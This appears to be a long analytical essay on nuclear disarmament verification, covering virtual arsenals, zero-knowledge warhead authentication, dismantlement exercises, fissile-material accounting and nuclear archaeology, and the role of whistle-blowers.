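A virtual arsenal is meant to deter violators with the prospect that other countries would rebuild their nuclear weapons too, but some violators might accept that. Ford imagines a country that fears a neighbour's much larger army. It might prefer both countries to have the bomb, because its neighbour could overrun it if neither did. Pakistan may see India in this way. In 2017 a Pakistani official told the *Financial Times* that the country would use all of its weapons if advancing foreign forces threatened its security. The prospect of India rearming too would do little to deter a government that thought like this.

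Ford adds that an ambitious regional power might find a world without nuclear weapons attractive, because abolition would remove the head start of distant nuclear powers. He also argues that if states wanted nuclear weapons only to deter other nuclear weapons, no state would want them after abolition, and breakout would not be a concern. Anyone who fears breakout therefore accepts that some governments want nuclear weapons for other reasons.

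Virtual arsenals offer no good solution to this. The weaker country fears a conventional attack, and its neighbour could threaten to launch one before the bomb was finished. The weaker country would need other protection, such as limits on the neighbour's army or an alliance it trusted. The RAND analysts recognised the difficulty, and made virtual abolition conditional on states relying on nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attacks on their own territory.

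This limits how far virtual arsenals can satisfy realists, the school of international relations to which Waltz belonged. Realists argue that states must protect themselves because no world government will do it for them, and many conclude that nuclear disarmament is neither feasible nor desirable. Acton (2016) points out in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* that virtual abolition appeals to the same self-help reasoning. A state that could rebuild would not have to trust the United Nations or its rivals' good faith. That should reassure a government that wants nuclear weapons only because others might get them, but not one that wants them as a defence against a stronger army.

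Acton analyzes the conditions under which virtual deterrence would be stable, meaning that states would have very little reason to rearm merely because an adversary might. It would help if all states could rebuild at about the same speed, but their capacities differ. In a 2010 paper that Ford cites, Acton and two co-authors noted that Russia regularly remakes its warheads while the United States maintains old ones, so Russia could probably make far more plutonium pits in a year. Waltz expected governments to worry "incessantly" about falling behind, and Ford foresees an arms race in the speed of rebuilding. Being slower would matter much less if a state's factories could survive whatever a faster rival did to them, because its government could then safely wait for firm evidence of cheating before responding.

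### Survival and inspection

Almost everyone who has written about virtual arsenals agrees that they must be able to survive an attack. Drell and Jeanloz thought this was achievable, because modern tunnelling would let states keep their rebuilding capacity "hardened, buried, and distributed" deep underground. Ford replies that burying the sites would not remove the "showstopper" problem. A store of plutonium and a workshop might both survive an attack and still be useless if nobody could get from one to the other.

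The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. Storage deep underground seems to have protected the enriched uranium, as Drell and Jeanloz would expect, but Iran lost the use of its known enrichment plants, which were much of what it needed to use the uranium quickly.

Spare sites would help if they could take over from one another. Herman Kahn gave an example from tank production. The best turret for the American M-60 tank was a single casting that only a few foundries could make, so Kahn recommended a slightly worse turret made of several pieces that almost any foundry could cast.

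Suppose that rebuilding takes four steps, each at a separate site, and that each site has the same, independent chance of surviving an attack. The table gives the chance that the state can still complete all four steps.

| Arrangement | Each site has a 90% chance of surviving | Each site has a 50% chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of four sites | 66% | 6% |
| Three separate chains, twelve sites in all | 96% | 18% |
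| Twelve sites, three for each step, all able to work together | 99.6% | 59% |

Twelve sites that can work together do far better than three separate chains and cost about the same to build. But they depend more on roads and communications, which the calculation assumes will survive. Judging by the cost of the new American pit plant, few countries could afford either arrangement.

The right-hand column shows what could happen if an attacker knew more about the sites, and inspections would reveal a good deal about them. Inspectors have to know where a state keeps its rebuilding capacity to tell whether it has more than the treaty allows. They would also have to visit during drills, because a team practising how to rebuild weapons could look much like a team that was actually rebuilding them. Each visit would confirm which sites mattered. Mazarr accepted that verification and survivability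 "trade off fairly directly" and was not sure that anyone could resolve the problem.

A state could protect itself by keeping some sites secret, but other states would have good reason to treat a secret site as breakout. Building deep underground would be better, since a deep tunnel is hard to destroy even when the enemy knows where it is. A state could also let inspectors learn how much it has without revealing where all of it is on a given day. In 1979 the Carter administration planned to move 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, with openings that would let Soviet satellites check the number. President Reagan cancelled the scheme two years later.

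Something similar might work for stored weapon parts, but not for factories, which cannot move. Under inspection, a virtual arsenal of stored parts would therefore be easier to protect than one that had to be rebuilt from scratch. It would also be ready within days or weeks, so other states would have very little time to discover that assembly had begun.

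## Proving that a warhead is real and has been dismantled

Before inspectors could watch for new nuclear weapons, they would have to be sure that the old ones were gone. No arms treaty has required such proof. By 2013 the United States and Russia had cut their combined arsenals from more than 60,000 warheads to about 16,000. But inspectors counted submarines, missile silos and other delivery systems, and did not check what happened to the warheads, according to Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013).

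A warhead is easier to disguise than a missile or submarine because it would fit in a van. A state that wanted to cheat could hand over a dummy and keep the weapon. The warhead's owner will not let foreigners look inside it, because the design would help other countries build bombs and might help an enemy defeat the weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. An inspector therefore has to become confident that a sealed container holds a real warhead without learning how it is built.

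### From the missile to the store

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States helped set up in 2014, has studied this problem for longer than any other large group of countries. It divides the dismantlement of a warhead into 14 steps (Switzerland and the United States, *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, 2024). The table uses a shorter sequence.

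| Stage | What inspectors could do | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Visit sites at random and compare the numbers with the list | Leave warheads off the list |
| Removal from the missile | Watch from a distance, then check that the missile is empty | Mount a dummy beforehand |
| Sealing in a container | Attach a tag and a seal | Switch the object before the seal goes on |
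| Transport and storage | Check seals and camera records | Open the container, or switch it for another |
| Authentication | Measure the radiation that comes from the object or passes through it | Interfere with the equipment |
| Dismantlement | Search the room before and after, and monitor every exit | Take out some of the fissile material unnoticed |
| Storage of the material | Seal the containers and return to check them | Put the material back into weapons later |

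Dismantlement here means separating a warhead's fissile material from the explosives around it. Inspectors could not watch, because they would see the secret design, so they would have to rely on controlling what entered and left the room. They also could not compare the weight of plutonium going in with the weight coming out, because the amount in a warhead is usually secret.

The tags, seals and cameras maintain a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where an object has been and who had access to it. If inspectors sealed a dummy into the container on the first day, a perfect chain would prove only that the same dummy reached the dismantlement plant, so at some point they have to test whether the object is a warhead.

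### Checking a few properties, or comparing with a known warhead

One of the two classic tests of whether a warhead is real is the attribute method. The two sides agree on a few properties that any warhead of the relevant kind should have, and the equipment checks for them. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this method from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Their system checked that plutonium was present, that there was more than a minimum amount, and that its mix of isotopes was within agreed limits.

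The weakness is that the host, the state that owns the warhead, knows exactly what it has to match. If the agreed minimum were half of what a warhead contains, the host could keep the other half and still pass. A stricter minimum would leave less room for cheating but reveal more about the design. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that attributes that closely describe real warheads may themselves be secret.

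The template method compares each object with a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. A detailed radiation measurement serves as a fingerprint, and the two fingerprints should match. This is harder to fool, because the host would have to copy the whole fingerprint and not only exceed a few thresholds. It can also tell one type of warhead from another. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), judged that deep cuts would need this stricter test, although governments had so far preferred attributes, partly because an attribute test need not involve a classified object. (This is the physicist Alexander Glaser, not the political scientist Charles Glaser who wrote about small arsenals.)

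Both methods traditionally need an information barrier. The equipment measures the warhead in full, but electronics hide the data and show only a green or a red light. The host must be sure that the device does not leak secrets (certification), and the inspector must be sure that the green light can be trusted (authentication). Each check makes the other harder. The device would probably stay in the host's hands between inspections, so the inspector would want to take it apart to look for tampering, but the host would not want the inspector to handle a machine that had just measured a warhead. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes how an inspector could siphon off data and how an owner could make harmless objects pass as warheads.

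### A measurement that reveals nothing

In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Glaser, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston proposed to avoid the problem by never recording the secret data. Their method uses an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else.

They explain it with marbles. Alice has two bags that contain the same number of marbles, and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares pairs of buckets. The two buckets in each pair hold the same large number of marbles, which she keeps secret. Bob opens all the pairs but one to check that she has been honest. Alice then pours one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot work out what that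 number was.

In the warhead version, a beam of neutrons passes through the object and strikes an array of detectors on the far side. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a shadow picture of the inside. Because that picture is secret, the host privately adds counts to the detectors beforehand so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

Suppose both sides have agreed on a total of 5,000 counts per detector. (Glaser and his colleagues used this total in simulations; the other figures here are invented.) The host knows that at one position a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 1,200 counts, so it preloads that detector with 3,800. At another position the warhead would add 2,000, so the host preloads 3,000. After the measurement, every detector reads about 5,000. The inspector already knew this number and learns nothing from seeing it.

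Because neutrons arrive at random, the readings will vary around 5,000, typically by about 71, the square root of the expected count. The preloads must contain the same kind of randomness, or the scatter itself could reveal information about the warhead. If a fake let through enough neutrons to add 1,500 counts at the first position, the detector would read about 5,300. The excess of 300 is more than four times the typical scatter, and a genuine warhead would very rarely produce it.

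The host might try to hide the fake by preloading 3,500 instead of 3,800. To prevent this, the host must offer detectors in pairs, and the inspector chooses at the last moment which one to use on the suspect object and which on the trusted warhead. If the doctored detector ends up on the trusted warhead, it reads 4,700. A host with one correctly loaded detector and one doctored one has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection once, and about a 3 percent chance of doing so five times in a row. Doctoring both detectors would not help, since the trusted warhead would then always give the wrong reading.

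The detectors, which need no electronics, are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. Some droplets turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, and the inspector counts the bubbles. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, simulated the method on a non-nuclear test object. They set the test to wrongly flag 5 percent of genuine items, which inspectors would then test again. When they replaced the object's tungsten rings with lead in the simulation, a sample of 60 to 65 detectors missed the change less than 1 percent of the time.

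### In the laboratory

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues ran the first physical test at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a hood and measured them with seven detectors, to an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles. A matching arrangement passed, with readings that varied no more than they often would by chance.

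They then tried four fakes. The test easily caught three: one with the cubes swapped from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. In the fourth, they replaced a steel cube with an aluminium one, which changed the readings much less. A genuine item would produce readings that unusual 1.3 percent of the time, so inspectors would have caught this fake with a 5 percent threshold but missed it with a 1 percent threshold. Longer exposures would help because random scatter falls from about 3 percent of a count of 1,200 to 1.4 percent of a count of 5,000.

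Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a bolder cheat, who presents nine fakes alongside the one trusted warhead and prepares a matching preload for each. The inspector assigns the ten preloads at random, so there is a 1 in 10 chance that the trusted warhead gets the right one and the cheat goes undetected. If the test misses a mismatch 10 percent of the time, the cheat's overall chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A second, independent round would reduce it to less than 4 percent.

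This experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Fast-neutron images also show shape better than they distinguish isotopes of the same element, and a fake could have the right shape but the wrong uranium isotopes. Researchers at MIT have worked on methods that respond to particular isotopes. Their 2017 experiment used high-energy X-rays and could tell stand-ins for genuine warheads from hoaxes. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. They put a filter of secret composition in the beam with the object, so an inspector could at most work out the combined mass and isotopic makeup of the object and filter.

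Engel and Danagoulian used a large research facility because it was convenient and had a precise neutron beam, but they thought smaller sources might also work. Later work, including *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), has moved towards compact neutron sources that might fit in a dismantlement plant. According to the same paper, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have developed a related zero-knowledge method. This matters because a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need China to trust the equipment too.

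A panel at Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories, reviewed the 2014 proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, liked the inspector's last-minute choice of detectors, but raised several problems:

- A failed test can reveal secrets. If the container is slightly out of place, the readings will no longer be flat, and an honest host gives away part of the design. Small errors could also add up over many inspections.
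- Inspectors would want to see the equipment reject a fake, to know that it works. That would also expose part of the preload.
- Each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, so inspectors could not repeat it as freely as a computer repeats a cryptographic test.
- The method shows only that the objects match. If the trusted warhead is not really a warhead, every object could be an empty container.

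Shuffling the detectors before anyone reads them would partly answer the first two, because nobody could then tell which part of the object an odd count came from. Glaser and his colleagues had suggested this in 2013. The Sandia panel also suggested it, but was not sure that even the shuffled counts would be safe to share.

The last problem, finding a warhead that inspectors can trust is real, affects every template method. The usual proposal is for inspectors to pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defense. Princeton University describes a variation in which inspectors measure a large group of warheads, including some from deployed missiles. If some must be real and all are identical, then all are real. This is a good solution while countries still have deployed missiles, but it would stop working as they approached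 zero. Inspectors would need to choose a trusted warhead of each type early, then guard it until they had tested the last weapon of that type. In the 2014 method, the trusted warhead has to be present at every inspection, so it would also be among the last to be dismantled.

### Rehearsals

In 2007, Britain and Norway began the first joint exercises in verifying dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. In the main exercise, held in Norway in 2009, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host and British specialists played the inspectors, who followed a mock weapon containing a radioactive source through a pretend dismantlement. The two countries found that a host could give foreign inspectors useful access without showing them everything. Following the object did not prove that it had been a real weapon at the start, and Britain and Norway went on to design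 an information barrier together. Hiroshima for Peace reports that the United States and Sweden joined them in 2015 in a group called the Quad, which held a larger exercise in 2017.

The International Partnership has covered more stages of the process. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that helps to run the partnership, lists five exercises and demonstrations from 2018 and 2019 in its *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report*. At Chalk River in Canada, participants watched experimental techniques for detecting whether weapons-grade material was present or absent, which inspectors would need when they searched a dismantlement room. Germany and France led an exercise called NuDiVe, in which inspectors had to make sure nobody diverted material during a simulated dismantlement. The two countries repeated it in 2022. A virtual exercise in June 2021 covered removing a warhead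 from a mobile missile.

In its third phase, planned to end in 2025, the partnership invented a country called Ipindovia with 500 warheads. One group worked out how to verify that the country had reduced its arsenal to zero, and another worked out how to verify that the arsenal stayed at 500. Switzerland and the United States reported in 2024 that the partners had identified "a substantial toolkit" of procedures and technologies, but "much work remains to be done". They hoped to begin a fourth phase in early 2026.

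These exercises give good reason to think that inspectors and hosts could agree on procedures. They are weaker evidence that inspectors could detect determined cheating, because the participants were partners and no real warhead was at stake. The membership is also a problem, because the 30 countries on the 2024 list include the United States, Britain and France but not Russia, China or any of the four nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia alone has about 44 percent of the world's warheads.

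### A sealed history for each warhead

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes that states keep a digital "passport" for each of their warheads. Each time a state moved, repaired or dismantled a warhead, it would add an entry with the time, place, operation and people involved.

The other side would receive only a commitment, which is a short code computed from the entry. Nobody can read the entry from the code, and the owner cannot later produce a different entry that fits it. Each entry also includes the code of the previous one, so an entry changed later would no longer match the code stored in the next. Each code comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry follows the treaty's rules, for instance that a dismantlement took place at an approved site.

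At agreed intervals, each side could ask the other to open parts of some envelopes. Suppose the United States repairs a warhead at its Pantex plant in Texas and sends Russia the code. Months later, Russia asks what the event was and where it happened. The United States reveals only those two facts and a link to the previous entry, and Russia checks them against the code. Russia could also compare the answer with its satellite pictures. If a blizzard delays a train beyond the permitted time, the owner marks the entry as an exception and explains it.

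The prototype computes the codes using an American and a Russian standard together, so neither country has to trust the other's standard. Creating one proof took about 37 minutes, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. At 10,000 entries a day, an owner would need about 260 computers like the rented ones used in the test, running continuously, which a nuclear power could easily afford.

The proofs show only that the entries are consistent. An official could still enter a false location or create a passport for a dummy. Perry and Zhukov reply that both countries already keep inventory databases for their own use and have strong reasons to keep them accurate. False records could lead a country to lose track of a weapon, and foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancy. This is fairly convincing for warheads that move around with the armed forces, because many people handle them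 and one lie would require many more. It is less convincing for a few warheads that a small group puts into storage and never touches, since they would produce no events to record. The system would still need on-site inspections, and its designers present it as a complement to them.

### Warheads that nobody declared

In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a 2015 talk at Los Alamos, Glaser and Goldston distinguish between checking that a state's declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. A declaration is correct if every listed object is what the state says it is, and complete if the state has no other warheads. They call completeness very important too, but their method does not address it.

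Suppose Ipindovia declares 500 warheads but has 520. It hands over 500 genuine ones with every seal intact. Every detector reads about 5,000, and the passports match what the inspectors find. The inspectors would see the same results if Ipindovia had only 500, so these measurements, however good, cannot reveal the other 20. Kahn argued that a violation of this size would matter most once everyone else had disarmed.

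Sealed declarations could make such a plan harder if states exchanged them early. A 2005 report from the American National Academies suggested that states could commit to full lists of their stockpiles in coded form and reveal them gradually. A government that sealed its list while it still had thousands of warheads, and did not expect to give them all up, would have had little reason to omit twenty, and a later government that wanted to keep twenty could not quietly remove them. But a state that planned ahead could leave them out from the beginning, and inspectors would then need other evidence, such as fissile material the state had produced and could not account for.

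## Accounting for fissile material and the problem of hidden stocks

A state can leave a warhead off a list, but it must have produced or acquired the fissile material inside. If inspectors knew how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium a state had ever acquired, and could account for all of it, they would not have to search for hidden warheads. They would calculate a material balance by adding up everything the state had produced or bought, subtracting what it had exploded, burned in reactors, thrown away or sent abroad, and comparing the result with what was in storage. Any shortfall in storage is called the inventory difference, and a large weapons programme almost always has one.

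### The American accounts

The United States has published more about its stocks than any other nuclear power. The Department of Energy issued a plutonium account in 1996 and revised it in *The United States Plutonium Balance* (2012). The table gives both versions in tonnes.

| | Up to 1994 | Up to 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Exploded in tests and in war | 3.4 | 3.4 |
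| Discarded as waste | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Consumed in reactors or decayed | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Sent abroad or to industry | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Classified transfers and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Amount that should remain | 102.3 | 97.8 |
| Amount in the inventory | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The 2.8 tonnes in the first account come to 350 significant quantities. Most of this plutonium was probably never stolen or diverted. In *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the 1996 account, the department blamed poor measurements of waste and of material stuck in pipes and equipment, as well as spills and errors in recording and rounding. About 68 percent of the difference arose before the late 1960s, when instruments were worse, and the sites that handled the most plutonium had the largest differences. Measurement error would produce that pattern. The department still thought it imprudent to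 rule out theft as the cause of a small difference.

The cleanup of old plants supports the innocent explanation. Workers at Rocky Flats and at Hanford, a plutonium production site in Washington State, recovered about 0.4 tonnes that had been recorded as missing. A review of the waste that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho between 1954 and 1970 raised the estimate of its plutonium content from about 330 kg to 1,100 kg. Counting this extra plutonium would reduce the national difference to about 1.6 tonnes, or roughly 200 significant quantities.

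But the new waste figures are estimates too. The department put the plutonium in American waste at 9.7 tonnes in 2009, while the physicist Malte Göttsche cites an estimate of 12.7 tonnes in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (2024). Those figures differ by more than the inventory difference. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* also raises the possibility that finding more plutonium in the waste means the country made more than it had estimated, which would leave the missing plutonium unaccounted for.

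The uranium account has similar problems. By 1996 the United States had acquired 864.4 tonnes of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and still held 620.3 tonnes. According to the Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium*, the books matched the inventory exactly, but only because the department counted an inventory difference of 3.2 tonnes as a removal. This difference equals 128 significant quantities and was split evenly between government and commercial sites. When the department tried to balance all the uranium, not just the uranium-235, it had 9.6 tonnes more than its records accounted for, probably because early records of blending were missing. It also corrected the difference at one plant from minus 43 kg to plus 113 kg, because the earlier figure had covered only a single year.

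These were honest accounts from a government with good records and no treaty to evade. A foreign inspector would have less information. A rival government might also wonder about 300 bombs' worth of plutonium that the United States could not locate, and the United States could not prove its explanation.

### What nobody knows about Russia and China

International inspectors or foreign monitors cover only about a tenth of the world's 1,810 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts. They cover less than 1 percent of the highly enriched uranium. The monitored share includes 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States has a right to inspect but probably doesn't at present.

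Of the nuclear powers, only the United States and Britain have published their military stocks. The British account is incomplete because officials destroyed many early records, and some surviving figures do not give a unit of mass. *Fissile material stocks* says that its estimates for other countries often have "large uncertainties".

A 1 percent error in the world's stock of material available for weapons would be about 570 significant quantities, if the uranium is 90 percent uranium-235. The same percentage error would be about 355 significant quantities for Russia's stock and about nine for China's.

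The real uncertainties are much larger than 1 percent. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (Connick, Hirst and colleagues, 2021) cites the panel's uncertainty of ±120 tonnes in past production of highly enriched uranium, and equates 120 tonnes to about 5,000 weapons. Nearly all of that uncertainty concerns Russia, whose entire arsenal is about 5,400 warheads. The physicist Hui Zhang estimated in 2017 that China had 14 ± 3 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 ± 0.6 tonnes of weapons plutonium. If both estimates were too low by the full margin, China would have enough additional material for about 180 bombs.

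Bollfrass's claim that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to matter would hold if inspectors knew China's stock to within 1 percent. They don't, and the estimate may be becoming less accurate. China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium after its 2016 declaration, and it is building two fast reactors that it has declared civilian but that can breed weapon-grade plutonium. Laura Mertes and colleagues note in *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026), a set of abstracts from a German Physical Society meeting, that nobody has published a study of how much plutonium these reactors could make. If China opened its records, the margin of error would presumably shrink a good deal.

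Other governments are also becoming more secretive, which SIPRI calls a worrisome trend. Plans to dispose of surplus material have stalled as well. The United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025, and Russia formally left a joint disposal agreement that October. France has said it will use material from its retired weapons to make new ones as necessary.

### Reading old plants

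Nuclear archaeology means estimating past production from physical traces at closed plants and in their waste. The best-established method applies to reactors with graphite cores, which the five recognised nuclear powers used in their early weapons programmes. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also change trace impurities in the graphite. The graphite usually stays in place while workers replace the fuel, so it keeps a record of the reactor's whole life. Britain let American specialists take samples from one of its reactors in 1994.

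This method can estimate a reactor's output to within a few percent in good conditions. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) points out that the method needs several hundred samples from across the core. Even a small percentage error matters for a large producer. American reactors made 103.4 tonnes of plutonium, so a 3 percent error would be 3.1 tonnes, more than the inventory difference that inspectors would be trying to explain. The method is harder to apply to some heavy-water reactors, which made tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads, as well as plutonium. In *Nuclear Archaeology to Distinguish Plutonium and Tritium Production Modes in Heavy-Water Reactors*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Göttsche and Glaser look for ways to tell the two kinds of production apart.

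Enrichment plants leave fainter traces. Connick and her colleagues at MIT studied PTFE (Teflon), a plastic that some plants use for gaskets. Uranium gas gives off alpha particles that slightly damage the plastic. Highly enriched uranium does more damage because enrichment also concentrates uranium-234, which is much more radioactive. The researchers fired similar particles at PTFE samples, then melted the samples and measured the heat they gave off as they recrystallised. Unexposed plastic gave off 18.9 joules per gram. They calculated that it would give off 20.5 after a plant had made reactor fuel and 27.3 after it had made weapon-grade uranium. They concluded that the test could detect the production of less than one weapon's worth.

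A single sample can mislead, because making a given amount of weapon-grade uranium leaves the same dose as making about 280 times as much reactor fuel. A second sample from elsewhere in the plant could show which of the two was made. However, the experiment was done with a particle accelerator, not with gaskets from a real enrichment plant. Most of the world's weapon-grade uranium also came from an older kind of plant, and using the method there is only a possibility so far.

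North Korea provides the best example of nuclear archaeology exposing a false declaration. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had extracted plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and showed inspectors the product, less than 100 grams. The isotope plutonium-240 made up 2.4 percent of that plutonium but about 2.25 percent of the plutonium in the waste, so the waste could not have come only from the declared extraction. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), the samples pointed to three rounds of extraction. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms more than it had declared, but could not fully reconstruct what had happened or determine exactly how much plutonium was missing.

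Newer research tries to get more information from the same kind of waste. Göttsche describes a simulated case in which a state declares one production run and hides another. Analysts could use the mix of isotopes to distinguish a 30-year-old run from a 10-year-old one and tell which had made weapon-grade plutonium. Benjamin Jung reported in 2026 that a statistical method had correctly reconstructed how two real reactors of different types had operated, using existing measurements of their fuel. Fabian Unruh and Göttsche are trying machine learning for the same purpose.

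Göttsche expects the methods to need at least another decade of development. Kretzschmar, Ostermann and Rademacher think significant uncertainty will probably remain even then, because plants ran for decades and some of the information is gone.

### How long South Africa took

When South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, it had to declare all its nuclear material. To judge whether the declaration was complete, inspectors went through thousands of pages of operating records in 1992 and 1993 and calculated how much highly enriched uranium the country should have made.

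The weak point was the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. South Africa had not measured precisely how much uranium-235 remained in it, and any error there carried over into the estimate for the enriched product. South Africa calculated the resulting uncertainty as 526 kg of uranium-235. That is 21 significant quantities, and the country had built six bombs. The gap between the expected and measured stocks was less than a fifth of that uncertainty. In 1993 the IAEA found the declaration consistent with the records, but it could not strictly rule out that South Africa had made more.

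Measuring the leftover material properly took several more years, after which inspectors said they had accounted for all the highly enriched uranium. The agency did not conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. South Africa had also let inspectors see records of the uranium parts in its bombs, which helped them judge that no others existed.

South Africa was close to the easiest possible case. The programme was small and recent, its records survived, and the government wanted inspectors to believe it. The American and Russian programmes were hundreds of times larger and began in the 1940s. But inspectors in South Africa accepted a gap in the inventory once they understood its cause and had watched the government cooperate in explaining it, which shows that they don't need an inventory difference of zero.

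### What better measurement could settle

Much of the present uncertainty comes from quantities nobody has measured well, and more money and access would reduce it. Inspectors could remeasure waste, sample old reactors and compare the results with operating records. If Russia allowed this, the margin of error might shrink from thousands of weapons to hundreds. A state would also find it hard to invent a large false history that agreed with several independent kinds of evidence.

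Some of the gaps are permanent. The United States exploded 3.4 tonnes of plutonium, which nobody can weigh. Some production reactors may no longer exist by the time inspectors want samples. The White House's *Transparency in the U.S. Highly Enriched Uranium Inventory* (2016) reports that American stocks fell from 740.7 tonnes in 1996 to 585.6 tonnes in 2013, but destroying surplus material does not make estimates of past production any more certain. As arsenals shrink, the same uncertainty becomes larger relative to what is left. Göttsche thinks that once the United States had only hundreds of warheads, the margin of error in its material might be equivalent to a similar number of warheads.

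Even a small programme would leave some material unaccounted for. Göttsche roughly estimates North Korea's stock at 35 kg of plutonium and 750 kg of highly enriched uranium. Assuming errors of 10 and 20 percent respectively, the uncertainty is equivalent to about seven warheads. Göttsche considers this acceptable if inspectors can rule out a militarily significant number. But after abolition even seven could be significant, for the reason Kahn gave.

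A proposal called "deferred verification" would postpone the hardest checks. A state declares all its weapons-usable material and divides it into two parts. Inspectors may check one part. The other, which includes the warheads, stays closed to them, and they measure material only as it leaves, so they don't have to inspect secret warhead designs. They can't compare the total they have measured with what the state should have produced until the closed part is empty, which is when an error would matter most.

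Measurements at declared plants cannot detect an undeclared plant, so material accounting has to be supplemented by people who notice signs of one.

### The freezer and the whistle-blower

Schelling thought it would be so easy to hide enough plutonium for a bomb that only the fear of a whistle-blower could make success "at all questionable". He meant this as a reason for pessimism, but some supporters of abolition have treated whistle-blowers as a serious part of the solution. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, proposed that a treaty require every country to give its citizens the legal right and duty to report violations.

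Insiders have exposed weapons programmes before. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona plant, gave photographs of it to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. When Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan in 1995, Iraq hurriedly handed over a mass of documents it had kept from inspectors for four years. But nobody who worked on South Africa's six bombs told the public about them before President de Klerk did.

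Citizen reporting should work better when more people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one will report it within ten years. If ten know, the chance is about 10 percent. Legal protection could make each person more likely to report, while in a dictatorship the individual chance might be close to zero. Whistle-blowers are thus a much better safeguard against a working weapons programme than against an old store of material that a few officials know about.

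Reports can also be false. An Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States used the story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. Intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake before the 1991 Gulf War, when they missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme. They might do better under a treaty that let inspectors follow up their leads, but their record is too poor for a government to assume that they would find a small store.

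Bollfrass noted that a cheat with hidden material would also need people who could make it into a weapon, and a way to deliver that weapon. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* treats a weapons complex as a large system of people, organisations and equipment that can break down, and a forgotten store would lose much of its value if this happened. The point about delivery is weaker, because states that gave up nuclear weapons would still have air forces, and some of their aircraft could presumably carry a bomb. A small cache would also still have some value without testing, since the Hiroshima bomb was of a type that nobody had tested.

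A hidden store of fissile material that only ten officials know about is likely to stay secret, but turning it into a weapon would take time. Keeping it ready for quick use would require a trained team, which means more possible informers and more activity for foreign intelligence to notice. Schelling was probably right that a government could hide the material, but he gave less reason to think that it could also hide, for decades, an organisation able to use the material at short notice. A government might instead keep the secret among a few people and assemble the team only in a crisis. Other states would then have their best chance of discovering the store, but perhaps only weeks to act.

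## What would follow once a violation was found

Abolition needs reliable enforcement as well as good inspectors, because finding a hidden store of plutonium does not get rid of it. In January 1961 Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later ran the American arms control agency, complained in the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" that governments argued about how to detect violations and paid too little attention to what they would do next. He argued that a government tempted to cheat would ask whether it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. If it thought it could, even near-certain detection would not stop it.

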